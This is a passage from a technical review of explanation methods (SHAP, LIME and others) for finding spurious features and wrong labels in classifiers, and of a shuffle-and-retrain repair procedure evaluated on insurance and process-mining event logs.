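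Of ten features linked to the label, the BERT classifier relied on nine and the RoBERTa classifier on six, although both had the same training data. In a test on film reviews, the classifier relied on none of the features. However, because both parts of the data come from the same source, the repeat count rules out chance but not a false link that runs through the whole collection. *UNMASK* leaves the judgement of whether a link is false to the language model that proposes the features, which is instructed to suggest only patterns that the task does not logically require.

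### The link has to fail in the feedback data

A spurious link produces a cluster of errors only in data where the link does not hold. Suppose 90% of the paper claims in the training data were positive because the one office that still used paper happened to handle mostly good claims. The classifier has learned to predict "positive" for every paper claim. It also predicts "positive" for online claims from Gold customers under 60, a sound but imperfect rule. No customer belongs to both groups. The table compares two possible feedback sets, one from the same office and one from elsewhere.

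| Feedback set | Pattern | Correct positives | Wrong positives | M-score, wrong against correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same office | Paper | 90 | 10 | −0.21 |
| Same office | Gold and under 60 | 150 | 50 | 0.21 |
| Elsewhere | Paper | 25 | 75 | 0.46 |
| Elsewhere | Gold and under 60 | 150 | 50 | −0.46 |

In the feedback set from the same office, the paper link reduces errors on the 100 paper claims from 90 to 10, because the classifier would otherwise predict "negative" for all of them. Most of the remaining errors come from the sound rule, so that rule gets the positive M-score. The repair procedure would therefore alter the records of Gold customers under 60, not the paper claims. In the data from elsewhere, the link increases errors from 25 to 75, and the scores change sign.

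A pattern gets a positive M-score exactly when the predictions that match it are wrong more often than all predictions of the same class. In the first feedback set, 60 of the 300 positive predictions are wrong, or 20%. A spurious link that failed 15% of the time would therefore still look like a mark of correct predictions. (This problem is separate from the M-score's blind spot for a feature that decides the prediction by itself.)

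*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to separate online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It was right for 94.0% of held-out posts from the same collection but only 57.3% of web pages on the two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The word "Posting", which came from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A version trained without many such words scored lower on the held-out posts (88.6%) and higher on the web pages (69.0%). The paper adds that participants in an earlier study had looked at many mistakes on these posts without noticing the problem.

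Explanations of correct predictions can reveal a spurious feature that explanations of errors miss. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, added coughs to the happy utterances in a collection of emotional speech. The test recordings had the same coughs, so the classifier's AUROC for "happy" rose from 0.761 to 0.943. An explainer based on a random forest located the coughs with an AUROC of 0.92. Bolaños and colleagues did not try KernelSHAP on the coughs, but the random forest did better than a version of KernelSHAP on other recordings.

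### A network-traffic detector

In *SoK*, a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) describe a case that needed all of these checks. They trained a gradient-boosting classifier on CTU-13, a public collection of network traffic, to recognise connections from malware-infected computers. Its balanced accuracy, the mean recall of the two classes, was 86.4%.

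SHAP values showed that the classifier relied heavily on the start time and source port of a connection. The start time is a clock reading, so every future connection will have a value outside the training range. When the researchers moved the start time of one harmless connection back by four weeks, the prediction changed from malicious (65% probability) to benign (94% probability). Operating systems assign source ports more or less arbitrarily, but the infected machines in CTU-13 happened to use only a few.

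Both features are useful within CTU-13, and balanced accuracy fell to 74.4% without them. Nadeem and colleagues call this an improvement, because real traffic would not follow the same patterns. They could identify the features as spurious only because they knew how networks work.

They then used SHAP and LIME to explain 140 predictions, including 20 false positives and 20 false negatives. For one false positive, the two methods gave different accounts:

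| Feature | SHAP value | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| Connection state = 54 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Bytes sent = 186 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| Start time | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Source port = 1703 | −0.11 | 0.17 |

Neither list explains why the prediction was wrong. The researchers found a likely cause only when they looked at the training data, where connections with state 54 or with 186 bytes sent were almost always malicious. They did not report altering these two values to see whether the prediction changed, which would have been a stronger test. The two features' SHAP values also have opposite signs, so at most one of them could have pushed the prediction towards "malicious".

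In a false negative, the largest SHAP value belonged to port 3389, which people use to control computers remotely. Attackers often target this port, so a security expert would expect it to raise suspicion, but it pushed the prediction towards "benign". The cause was again in the training data, since most of the CTU-13 traffic on that port was harmless.

Over all 140 connections, SHAP and LIME disagreed on 25.5% of the top three features. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) offers some evidence about which method to trust. It applies both to a model for which the exact importance of every feature can be found from the model's structure. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the agreement between KernelSHAP's ranking and the exact one was 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME's agreement was about 0.63 regardless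 of the number of samples. These figures favour SHAP, but they concern rankings over a whole data set, not explanations of single errors.

### Wrong labels

Suppose a clerk records a positive claim in the feedback set, from a 45-year-old Gold customer, as negative. The classifier's positive prediction then counts as an error even though it is correct. SHAP attributes the prediction to the customer being Gold and under 60, as it would for any true positive, and changing either value moves the prediction as it should. If most such mistakes come from one office, that office may get a high M-score even though the classifier doesn't use it. Someone has to reread a sample of the claims to find out whether the labels are wrong.

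Scattered labeling mistakes in the training data mostly add noise, but when mistakes affect a whole group, the classifier learns a false link between that group and the label, as with the Silver customers. SHAP may reveal the resulting spurious feature, but the underlying fault is in the labels.

Explanations are little help in finding individual training cases with wrong labels. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) gave the wrong label to 10% of a set of bird and dog photographs. They then compared explanations of the same photograph from two networks, one trained with its correct label and one with the wrong label. For every method tested, including KernelSHAP, the similarity between the two explanations was between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical images.

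Influence functions address the question more directly by estimating how much each training case contributed to the loss on a particular prediction. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) identifies the ten training cases that most harmed the prediction for a misclassified handwritten digit, and all ten had wrong labels. For a misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful cases had wrong labels.

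*X-WAD* (Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin, August 2026) describes a case in which explanations of errors did point to wrong labels. The researchers trained two language models on website requests labelled as normal. A request counts as an attack if its text is too improbable under the model. Their tool explains a prediction by colouring each piece of the request according to how improbable it is. They avoided SHAP partly because it requires many more runs of the model.

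The two models missed 24.0% and 14.8% of the attacks. One missed request contained a well-known command for reading a server's password file, yet the explanation left most of that command almost uncoloured. This suggested that the models had seen similar commands in training. The researchers collected attack patterns from the missed attacks, searched for them among the requests labelled as normal, and concluded that about 13.8% of the data set (roughly 125,000 of 908,000 requests) had the wrong label. After they corrected the labels and retrained the models, the miss rates fell to 3.0% and 2.1%.

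The size of the improvement is less certain than the existence of the problem. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin relabelled every normal request that matched one of the patterns and checked only some of them by hand. They also took the patterns from errors in the test set, and the relabelling changed that test set, so the miss rates before and after the correction were calculated over different sets of requests.

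### Missing information and small groups

SHAP cannot attribute a prediction to a feature that the classifier never receives. Suppose staff reject claims with forged receipts, but the data have no column for receipts. A Gold customer under 60 with a forged receipt gets a positive prediction and the same explanation as one with a genuine receipt. The false positives then have no distinctive pattern, or they share a feature that correlates with forgery, such as an office where forgeries are common.

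Changing the customer type changes the prediction, but the link between the Gold customer type and a positive label is as strong in the feedback data as in the training data, so Gold is not a spurious feature. An expert who compares correctly and incorrectly classified cases with nearly identical features may notice a feature that is missing from the table.

Missing context can make a useful feature look spurious. Dhara and Sheth examined false positives from toxic-comment classification, and in some of them the context made the trigger word harmless. If comments with that word are toxic as often in new data as in the training data, the word is a useful feature but not sufficient on its own.

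Errors can also occur because a group is small. Suppose the training data contain only 12 claims from one office, 10 of them negative, and the classifier applies the same rule to them as to all other claims. In the feedback set, the classifier makes six positive predictions for that office, all of them wrong. SHAP attributes these predictions mainly to the feature values Gold and under 60, and hardly at all to the office. The office can still appear among the error patterns because the M-score counts feature values, not SHAP values.

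Here, changing the office does not change the prediction, even though claims from that office are mostly negative in both data sets. The classifier has failed to learn a true link between the office and the outcome. Randomising the office in the training data would make that link even harder to learn.

Errors caused by a spurious feature can look like errors on a small group when the misclassified cases lack the feature. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that the researchers had added to the training pictures. It then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heatmap of one of these misclassified pictures could not mark the missing patch. The researchers found it by tracing the error to an influential training picture and marking the pixels responsible. Missing features are less of a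 problem in a table with a column for the patch, since SHAP can attribute part of the prediction to "patch = no".

### Overlapping classes and the cut-off

Some errors are unavoidable because cases with the same features have different outcomes. Suppose the classifier gives each of 40 claims with a complex check a 0.45 probability of being positive, and 18 of them (45%) are positive. With a cut-off of 0.50, all 40 get a negative prediction, and "complex check" appears in 18 false negatives. If the developer lowers the cut-off to 0.40, all 40 get a positive prediction, and "complex check" appears in 22 false positives. The classifier is the same in both cases, and so are the SHAP values, because they divide up the probability and not the final yes or no.

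The SHAP values of such claims are often a mix of positive and negative, which leaves the predicted probability near 50%. A developer can recognise overlap by comparing the predicted probability with the observed share of positive cases. In this example both are 45%, so the errors are expected. For Silver customers under 60, the classifier predicts a probability of 90% but none of the claims is positive, and overlap cannot explain that difference.

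The developer can check how much the cut-off contributes to the errors by moving it and recounting the cases in each quadrant. Errors with a predicted probability of 0.45 change quadrant, while those at 0.90 do not unless the cut-off becomes very high. Class overlap can be hard to distinguish from missing information, because recording another feature may separate classes that overlap on the current ones.

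### Can people spot a spurious feature?

The best-known evidence that explanations expose spurious features comes from an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. They trained a classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

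The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier before and after seeing LIME explanations for the same photographs.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
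|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test was easy because snow is simple to see and name, and the two errors were exactly the cases where the link failed. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without seeing explanations, so some students may have worked it out on a second look. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes later experiments, including one with huskies and wolves, that added a group with uninformative explanations. Those explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions, so merely seeing an explanation does not seem to help.

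In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 explanation methods, including KernelSHAP, on a network trained with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When shown skies and forests with no animal, the network assigned 97% of them to the class it had learned to associate with that background, so it clearly used the background. They then compared each method's explanations with a reference image that gave credit only to the background. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. KernelSHAP had the lowest score, but 0.78 still means that it picked up the background.

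People did not always act on this information. In the same study, 54 participants rated whether a company should sell various dog-breed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). This part used three gradient-based methods instead of SHAP. Across the three methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for a model that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the explanations for the second model highlighted an unexpected part of the picture, but some recommended selling it anyway.

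### Suspected and unsuspected signals

Checking a suspected spurious feature is easier than finding one that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this difference with X-rays and dog photographs in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same feature to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. They tested four gradient-based methods, a method that scores concepts chosen by the user (TCAV), and influence functions, but not SHAP.

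For the gradient-based methods, they measured three similarities between explanations. The scores below are for hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Situation | What the measure compares | Three methods | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected signal | The faulty model's explanation of a tagged image with an ideal one that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unsuspected signal | The faulty and the sound model's explanations of an untagged image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
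| False alarm | The faulty and the sound model's explanations of a tagged image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

A high score is good in the first row, where it means the explanation marks the tag, but bad in the other two. If both models have similar explanations for untagged images, the developer cannot detect the faulty one from them. Similar explanations for tagged images make the sound model appear to rely on the tag too. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods could confirm a visible signal the developer already suspected, but could not reliably reveal an unsuspected one. None of the methods worked well for the blurred background.

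The second row supports this conclusion less than it may seem to. Under the researchers' rule of thumb, a similarity between 0.2 and 0.4 is weak, so the two models' explanations did differ for three of the four methods. The scores don't show whether a developer with only the faulty model would notice anything odd.

In a study with 200 participants, some knew that spurious signals were possible and others did not. Among those who did not know, the median recommendation for a faulty model was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation tested. The explanations made these participants more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who knew, only the participants who used TCAV rejected the model, with a median recommendation of 2.

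Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected to the measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* and reached a more favourable result. They showed that the similarity scores could fail to reveal that an explainer was useless. For example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the suspected-signal measure, while ideal heatmaps scored 1.

They instead trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes, then trained another classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model behind it was faulty or sound. They trained this classifier on explanations from 140 of the models and tested it on explanations from the other 60. Its accuracy is the divergence score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The explanation methods again did not include SHAP.

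| Type of explanation | First set of shapes | Second set of shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (Integrated Gradients) | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training cases | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

On the second set, heatmaps revealed which models were faulty even when the pictures came from unrelated classes and did not contain the planted signal. But Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

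The two results are compatible. An explanation may carry traces of a spurious feature that a trained classifier can detect but a person cannot. However, the classifier was trained on explanations from 70 faulty models with the same planted signal. A developer who has only one model and does not suspect a spurious feature has no comparable examples to learn from.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests have also produced mixed results. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closest to searching for an unsuspected signal. Its pipeline looks for sounds that recur in the parts of recordings marked as important by explanations. The researchers planted five false links, and the classifiers learned four of them. The pipeline clearly identified three of the four but described the other too vaguely, as a continuous sound instead of wind.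 It raised no false alarms for models that had learned no false link.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether explanations reflect how much a model relies on a planted feature. The researchers added a coloured block to a share of each class's training images, ranging from 0% to 100%. The importance that their method gave to real concepts fell along with accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two data sets. Such a decline suggests that the predictions depend on something else, but a developer with only one model has no others to compare it with.

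False alarms remain a concern for SHAP in particular. Gradient SHAP, a version for neural networks, was one of the five methods that raised false alarms about watermarks in Clark and colleagues' experiments. The results resembled those of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model.

More information can also make people less critical. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports an online experiment in which some participants saw extra material, such as accuracy statistics, alongside the explanations. As the title indicates, this material increased support for a model that discriminated by race or gender. An expert reviewing error patterns should therefore probably see the counts for each pattern before the classifier's overall scores.

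*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) uses a control that developers can apply to tabular data. The control takes a column that was irrelevant in training and changes it in the test data so that it follows the label. The model could not have learned this link, so an explainer that presents the column as a reason for the predictions is giving a false positive. Running the same control on the feedback set would show how often SHAP puts an irrelevant column among the top ten pairs, before anyone changes the training data because of one.

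## Shuffling the training data and retraining

After listing the error patterns, the developer changes the training cases that match them and retrains the classifier. Rizzi and colleagues call this change shuffling, although it replaces values at random instead of rearranging them. It is meant to weaken the wrong links in the training data while leaving the right ones intact.

### The algorithm

The algorithm starts from two lists. One contains conditions typical of correct predictions, such as "Gold and under 60". The other contains conditions typical of errors, with the values to change marked, such as Silver in "Silver and under 60".

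1. Protect. Set aside every training case that matches a condition typical of true positives or true negatives.
2. Select. Take each error condition in turn and find the remaining cases that match it.
3. Replace. In each selected case, replace every marked value with a random admissible value of the same feature. The label and the other features stay as they are.
4. Retrain. Put the protected cases back and fit a new classifier to the whole set.

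Any unprotected case that matches an error condition gets new values, whether its label is positive or negative.

In the description, the validation set gets the same changes. This makes sense, because a validation set with the old link would favour settings that help the classifier exploit that link. However, the list of experimental steps mentions only the training set.

Two details of the replacement step are unclear, and both affect how strong the repair is. First, the text says that a value is replaced with "another one", but in the example VIP is among the possible replacements for VIP. Second, the text does not specify whether a case that keeps its old value can be selected again under the next error condition. With k = 3 there are nine conditions for each kind of error, so the same Silver customer might go through the random replacement up to nine times.

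### When protection goes too far

Protection comes first, so a single broad condition can block the whole repair. The earlier example with 60 wrong and 100 correct positive predictions had six candidate patterns. With k = 1, the protected condition is "Gold and under 60", and the Silver customers' data can be changed. With k = 3, the patterns most typical of true positives are {Gold}, {Gold, under 60} and {under 60}. {under 60} is included with a score of only 0.01, because it matches 96% of the correct predictions and 95% of the wrong ones.

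{Under 60} is also the pattern most typical of positive predictions. Combining it with itself gives the condition "under 60", which protects every customer under 60, including all the Silver customers that the procedure should change. The retrained classifier would then make the same errors as before.

A real run has more candidates, so a more specific one would probably take third place. A developer can also easily guard against the problem by requiring a minimum M-score as well as a place in the top k, and by counting how many training cases the algorithm changed.

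### Four hundred Silver customers

The following hypothetical calculation illustrates the effect of shuffling. It does not use Rizzi and colleagues' data. Suppose the training set of 2,304 claims has 1,800 from customers under 60: 400 Regular, 400 Silver, 600 Gold and 400 VIP. The training labels are positive for all Gold and Silver customers and negative for the others, but only the Gold customers should be positive.

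The Gold customers are protected. Each of the 400 Silver customers gets a random type, so on average 100 end up in each of the four types, including Silver. All 400 keep their positive labels.

| Customers under 60 | Positive before | Positive after one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 of 400 (0%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Silver | 400 of 400 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Gold | 600 of 600 (100%) | 700 of 700 (100%) |
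| VIP | 0 of 400 (0%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

Only a quarter as many cases now support the false link, but every young Silver customer in the training data is still positive. A classifier flexible enough to isolate these 100 customers will keep predicting "positive" for them.

The repair therefore depends on the classifier ignoring small groups. Suppose customer type is stored as four yes-or-no columns, and each leaf of the tree must hold at least 200 training cases. Before the shuffle, the tree can put the 400 Silver customers in their own leaf. After the shuffle it can't, so they might share a leaf with the Regular and VIP customers. Of the 1,100 customers in that leaf, 300 (27%) are positive, so the prediction for Silver becomes "negative", which is correct. But if the software lets one split send several types to the same side, the tree can group Silver with Gold and repeat the old error.

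More passes would make the group smaller still:

| Passes | Silver customers left | Positive share among Regular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 1 | 100 | 20% |
| 2 | 25 | 24% |
| 3 | 6 | 25% |

The result also depends on how many values the feature has. A yes-or-no feature keeps its old value in half of the selected cases, while an activity drawn from a list of 17, as in the insurance log, keeps its old value in about 6%.

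### Where the wrong labels go

The Silver error comes from wrong labels. Shuffling leaves those labels in place and changes customer types that were correct. After one pass, the training data contain 100 young Regular customers and 100 young VIPs with positive claims, none of whom existed.

This does little harm here because 20% is well below the cut-off of 0.50. But the classifier's probabilities get worse, since it should give a young Regular customer a probability near zero and will now give about 0.20.

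The harm is greater if one of the types is rare. If the training set had only 60 young VIPs, adding the 100 newcomers would make 100 of 160 (63%) positive. The classifier would start to predict "positive" for young VIPs, so the repair would have replaced one false link with another. This happens because every admissible value is equally likely to be chosen as a replacement, however rare it is in the data. Choosing replacements according to how common they are would reduce the risk.

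Copies of a feature cause a different problem. If the table also has a card code that duplicates the customer type, shuffling the customer type leaves the card code unchanged. The retrained classifier can then get the old customer type from the card code and make the same errors. A developer has to mark both columns and should give them matching new values.

### A spurious feature with correct labels

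Shuffling makes more sense when the labels are right but the feature is misleading, as with the paper claims in the earlier example. Suppose the training data contain 400 paper claims, of which 360 are positive, and 1,000 online claims, of which 300 are positive. Changing a positive paper claim's channel to "online" creates a record that could well be real, since the channel does not affect the outcome.

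But again, the link between channel and label remains strong, even though fewer claims are on paper. About 200 claims stay on paper, and because the selection ignores labels, about 180 of them (90%) are positive, the same share as before. The online claims gain 180 positives and 20 negatives, which raises their positive share from 30% to 40%. The gap between the two channels' positive shares shrinks only from 60 to 50 percentage points.

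Some of the gap remains because the algorithm moves values in only one direction. It takes paper claims out of the paper group but puts no online claims into it, so the remaining group is not diluted.

### Permuting the feature instead

The usual way to remove a link between a feature and a label is to permute the feature's column, which shuffles its values among the cases. Permuting the channel column over the whole training set would give paper and online claims the same positive share, 47%, without changing the number of each.

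For customer type, a full permutation is too destructive, because it removes the information about Gold along with the false link. A more careful version would leave the protected customers alone and permute customer type only among the others under 60. (Permuting it among the 400 Silver customers alone would change nothing, since they all have the same value.) The table gives the expected positive shares among customers under 60:

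| Type | Correct labels | One pass of shuffling | Permuting everyone | Permuting only the unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0% | 20% | 56% | 33% |
| Silver | 0% | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Gold | 100% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| VIP | 0% | 20% | 56% | 33% |

A classifier that follows these shares with a cut-off of 0.50 would still get Silver wrong after one pass of shuffling, and would get Regular, Silver and VIP wrong after a full permutation. After the restricted permutation, it would get all four types right, but the probabilities for Regular and VIP customers would be more distorted. These results come only from arithmetic on one example, so the restricted version would need testing on real data before anyone preferred it.

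### Changing a rule about the order of events

Replacing a value in the two index encodings means changing one cell of the table. The DECLARE encoding, whose columns record whether rules about the order of activities hold, needs more care because one event can affect many rules.

Rizzi and colleagues give the example of a case with a single event, b, and four columns. Two of these, existence(a) and existence(b), record whether each activity happens. The others are response(a, b) and response(b, a), with −1 for a violated rule and 0 for one that never applied, as before. Suppose that the algorithm has to change existence(a) from −1 to 1:

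| | existence(a) | existence(b) | response(a, b) | response(b, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sequence: b | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only the first cell changed | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| New sequence: a, b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| New sequence: b, a | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

No sequence corresponds to the second row. If a happened, the rule about what follows a must apply, so response(a, b) cannot be 0. The researchers therefore change the sequence itself. They use alignment, which edits a sequence so that it meets a given rule, and then recompute all the columns from the edited sequence. In their example, alignment inserts a before b and produces the third row.

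Inserting a after b would have met the same target, but with the opposite values for the two response rules. This choice matters when the algorithm changes hundreds of cases. If it always put the new event first, every altered case would satisfy response(a, b). Altered cases tend to share a label, so the repair could create a new false link between that rule and the label. Choosing at random among the possible edits would avoid this.

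Alignment also guarantees only the rule it targets, so the edited sequence may still be one that the insurer's process could never produce, such as a decision before any check. The index encodings lack even this safeguard. Replacing the second event with a random activity can give a claim two questionnaires or none, and any data attached to the old event stay in place.

### Errors planted in the training labels

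Rizzi and colleagues first tested the procedure on three versions of the insurance log. One is the Silver experiment, and the other two also have errors planted in the training labels. The researchers used k = 3 and the encoding best suited to each version.

| Encoding | True rule for a positive case | Rule behind the training labels | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-index | Staff accept the claim | Acceptance is the fifth event | 0.58 | 0.75 |
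| Complex-index | Under 60 and Gold | Under 60 and either Gold or Silver | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| DECLARE | Staff accept the claim | Staff accept the claim, and no questionnaire follows a low medical history check | 0.59 | 0.70 |

All three scores rose substantially. The patterns the procedure found also correspond to the planted errors, some less directly than others.

In the Silver test, the top pattern is exactly the faulty value, customer type = Silver. The second and third patterns each combine it with an irrelevant value (a questionnaire as the second event and no earlier claims, respectively). Since the algorithm changes every value in an error pattern, it would have randomised these too. That does no harm here because neither affects the true label, but in another data set the extra values might belong to useful features.

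In the simple-index test, the top pattern is acceptance as the fourth event, and the other two add the checks that came before it. The procedure could not come closer than this because the classifier received only the first four events, which don't show whether the fifth was an acceptance. When acceptance came fourth, the wrong rule made the training label negative, and the classifier learned that. Claims accepted at the sixth event or later were also errors, but the first four columns don't record their acceptance.

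The DECLARE patterns are the hardest to read. Each combines three or four violated rules, such as "every questionnaire is eventually followed by acceptance". Together they describe claims in which the medical history check and the acceptance came before the questionnaire, which are the claims that the wrong rule excludes. But none of the top three patterns contains the rule that Rizzi and colleagues planted, which links the medical history check to a later questionnaire. A developer who did not already know that rule would have to infer it from its consequences.

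### How much of the damage the repair undid

Macro-F1 is hard to interpret as a number of errors, but one can estimate the number from the class shares. In the simple-index and DECLARE tests, the planted mistakes should produce only false negatives. If there were no other errors, the scores imply the following:

- Simple-index: the classifier recognised about 18% of the positive claims before the repair and about 44% after it.
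- DECLARE: it recognised about 19% before and about 35% after.

The errors in the Silver test should all be false positives, so a score of 0.76 corresponds to about 216 errors among the 960 test claims, and 0.96 to about 31. The repair removed most of the planted errors in this test, but in the other two tests the classifier still missed more than half of the positive claims.

A likely reason is that removing a link by shuffling doesn't teach the classifier the right one. Without the Silver link, a classifier that has learned "Gold and under 60" predicts "negative" for young Silver customers, which happens to be correct. In the simple-index test, the classifier has learned that acceptance as the fourth event means "negative". Randomising the fourth event makes this link rare, but no training case shows the opposite, because every claim accepted at that point has a negative label. The prediction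 then depends on the other three events. Training the same kind of classifier on correct labels would give the highest score to expect from those four events, which would be a fair standard for judging the 0.75.

The rise to 0.96 is also hard to explain with one pass of shuffling, because a quarter of the Silver customers would remain with positive labels. Repeated passes would explain it, since all three error patterns contain Silver. So would a replacement value that always differs from the old one, or a minimum leaf size. Counting the young Silver customers in the altered training set would settle the question.

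These tests favour the procedure in two ways. The researchers paired each planted error with an encoding that fits it, whereas a developer with an unknown error has to guess which encoding will reveal it. The feedback labels are also correct while the training labels are wrong, so the feedback set contains exactly the information that the training set lacks.

### Seven real data sets

The real data come from five event logs, two of which supply two prediction tasks each. Rizzi and colleagues gave the classifier only the early part of each case.

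| Data set | What the classifier predicts | Cases | Test cases (20%) | Larger class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPIC11, first task | Whether a cancer patient has one of two tumour-marker tests | 1,140 | 228 | 59.8% |
| BPIC11, second task | Whether one laboratory test is always followed by another | 1,140 | 228 | 78.3% |
| BPIC15_3 | Whether staff retrieve missing data after confirming receipt of a building application | 1,328 | 266 | 80.3% |
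| BPIC15_4 | The same, in another Dutch municipality | 577 | 115 | 84.1% |
| Production | Whether a factory rejects any work orders for an item | 220 | 44 | 53.2% |
| Sepsis, first task | Whether a patient returns to the emergency room within 28 days | 782 | 156 | 85.8% |
| Sepsis, second task | Whether the discharge is of an unusual type | 782 | 156 | 85.8% |

(In the second Sepsis task, the published shares make the "unusual" discharges 85.8% of the total, which is odd if the remaining type is the most common one. The two classes may have changed places in the table. Macro-F1 treats both classes alike, so a swap would not affect the scores.)

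Three encodings for each data set give 21 comparisons. At k = 3, Rizzi and colleagues found that macro-F1 rose in 19 and stayed the same in two. At k = 5 and k = 10, most scores still rose, but a few fell.

The results are not independent, because the three encodings of a data set describe the same cases with the same labels, and both tasks from one hospital log involve the same patients. If they were independent, nineteen improvements and no losses would be overwhelming evidence that the scores rise, since the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 500,000. Treating each log as a single result leaves five improvements out of five, which chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. That is some evidence that the scores rise, but it does not establish that they rise because the procedure found spurious features.

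### Scores close to constant guessing

Several of the original classifiers were barely better than no classifier at all. Suppose that a share q of the cases belongs to the larger class and a classifier always predicts that class. Its precision for the larger class is q and its recall is 1, so the F1 is 2q/(1 + q). The F1 for the smaller class is zero. The average is

macro-F1 = q/(1 + q)

This gives 0.445 for BPIC15_3 and 0.462 for both Sepsis tasks, and several of the original scores were close to these values. A classifier with such a score has learned almost nothing that helps it recognise the smaller class, so any change that makes it predict that class more often can produce a large gain.

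In a Sepsis test set with 22 cases in the smaller class and 134 in the larger one, a classifier that always predicts the larger class has a macro-F1 of 0.462. If a new classifier assigns ten cases to the smaller class and is right about five of them, its macro-F1 is 0.617. Those ten changed predictions raise the score by 0.155, even though both classifiers make 22 errors.

Randomising values in the training data could have this effect even if none of the randomised features is spurious. It makes some features less useful, so the trees choose different splits, and the new forest may just predict the smaller class more often. Lowering the cut-off for the smaller class would be a simpler way to get the same result.

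The procedure also works least well with such a classifier. The first M-score compares positive with negative predictions, so if the classifier rarely makes one of them, the comparison rests on a handful of cases. If it never does, the score is undefined. The Sepsis feedback set has only about 125 cases, with about 18 in the smaller class, so there are few cases in which to find patterns whatever the classifier predicts.

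### A gain that disappears and returns

The largest improvement on real data was from 0.43 to 0.97, at k = 3. There was no improvement at k = 5, but there was again at k = 10.

This result is hard to explain if the procedure simply found the faulty feature and repaired it, because the top ten patterns include the top five, which include the top three. The protected conditions added between k = 3 and k = 5 do not explain it on their own, since they are still there at k = 10 and would still have shielded the cases that needed to change. The extra error patterns at k = 5 might have damaged useful features, and the extra protection at k = 10 might have prevented that damage. Chance is at least as plausible, since both the replacement values and the random forest vary from run to run.

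The gain to 0.97 also means that the features contained nearly all the information needed for the prediction, and that the original forest did not use it. The features can be this informative in these data because some labels depend on activities that may already have taken place in the events given to the classifier. A misleading feature may have kept the original forest from using this information, but so may poorly chosen settings. Training the original forest again with a different random seed would help distinguish the two.

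The dependence on k is also a practical difficulty. A developer should choose k on validation data, before looking at the test set. Someone who tries 3, 5 and 10 on the test set and reports the best result will overstate the benefit.

### What counts as spurious in the real data

Nobody planted an error in the real logs, so there are no known answers to check the patterns against. Each data set also comes from a single log, so the problem of the paper claims from a single office applies here too. If Rizzi and colleagues split the cases at random, shuffling away a link that runs through the whole log would tend to lower the test score. With such a split, the links whose removal can raise the score are mostly chance patterns in the training set, and a small set like Production (about 106 training cases) will have many of them.

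If the researchers divided the cases by date, a link between a feature and the label might have weakened over time, and the test would better reflect the problem of spurious features. Either way, a higher macro-F1 on these data is little evidence of how well the classifier would do elsewhere. One could check this by repairing a classifier with data from BPIC15_3 and testing it on BPIC15_4, since the two datasets record the same process in different municipalities.

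### Three missing comparisons

Rizzi and colleagues compare each repaired classifier only with the original one. Three further comparisons would make the results much easier to interpret.

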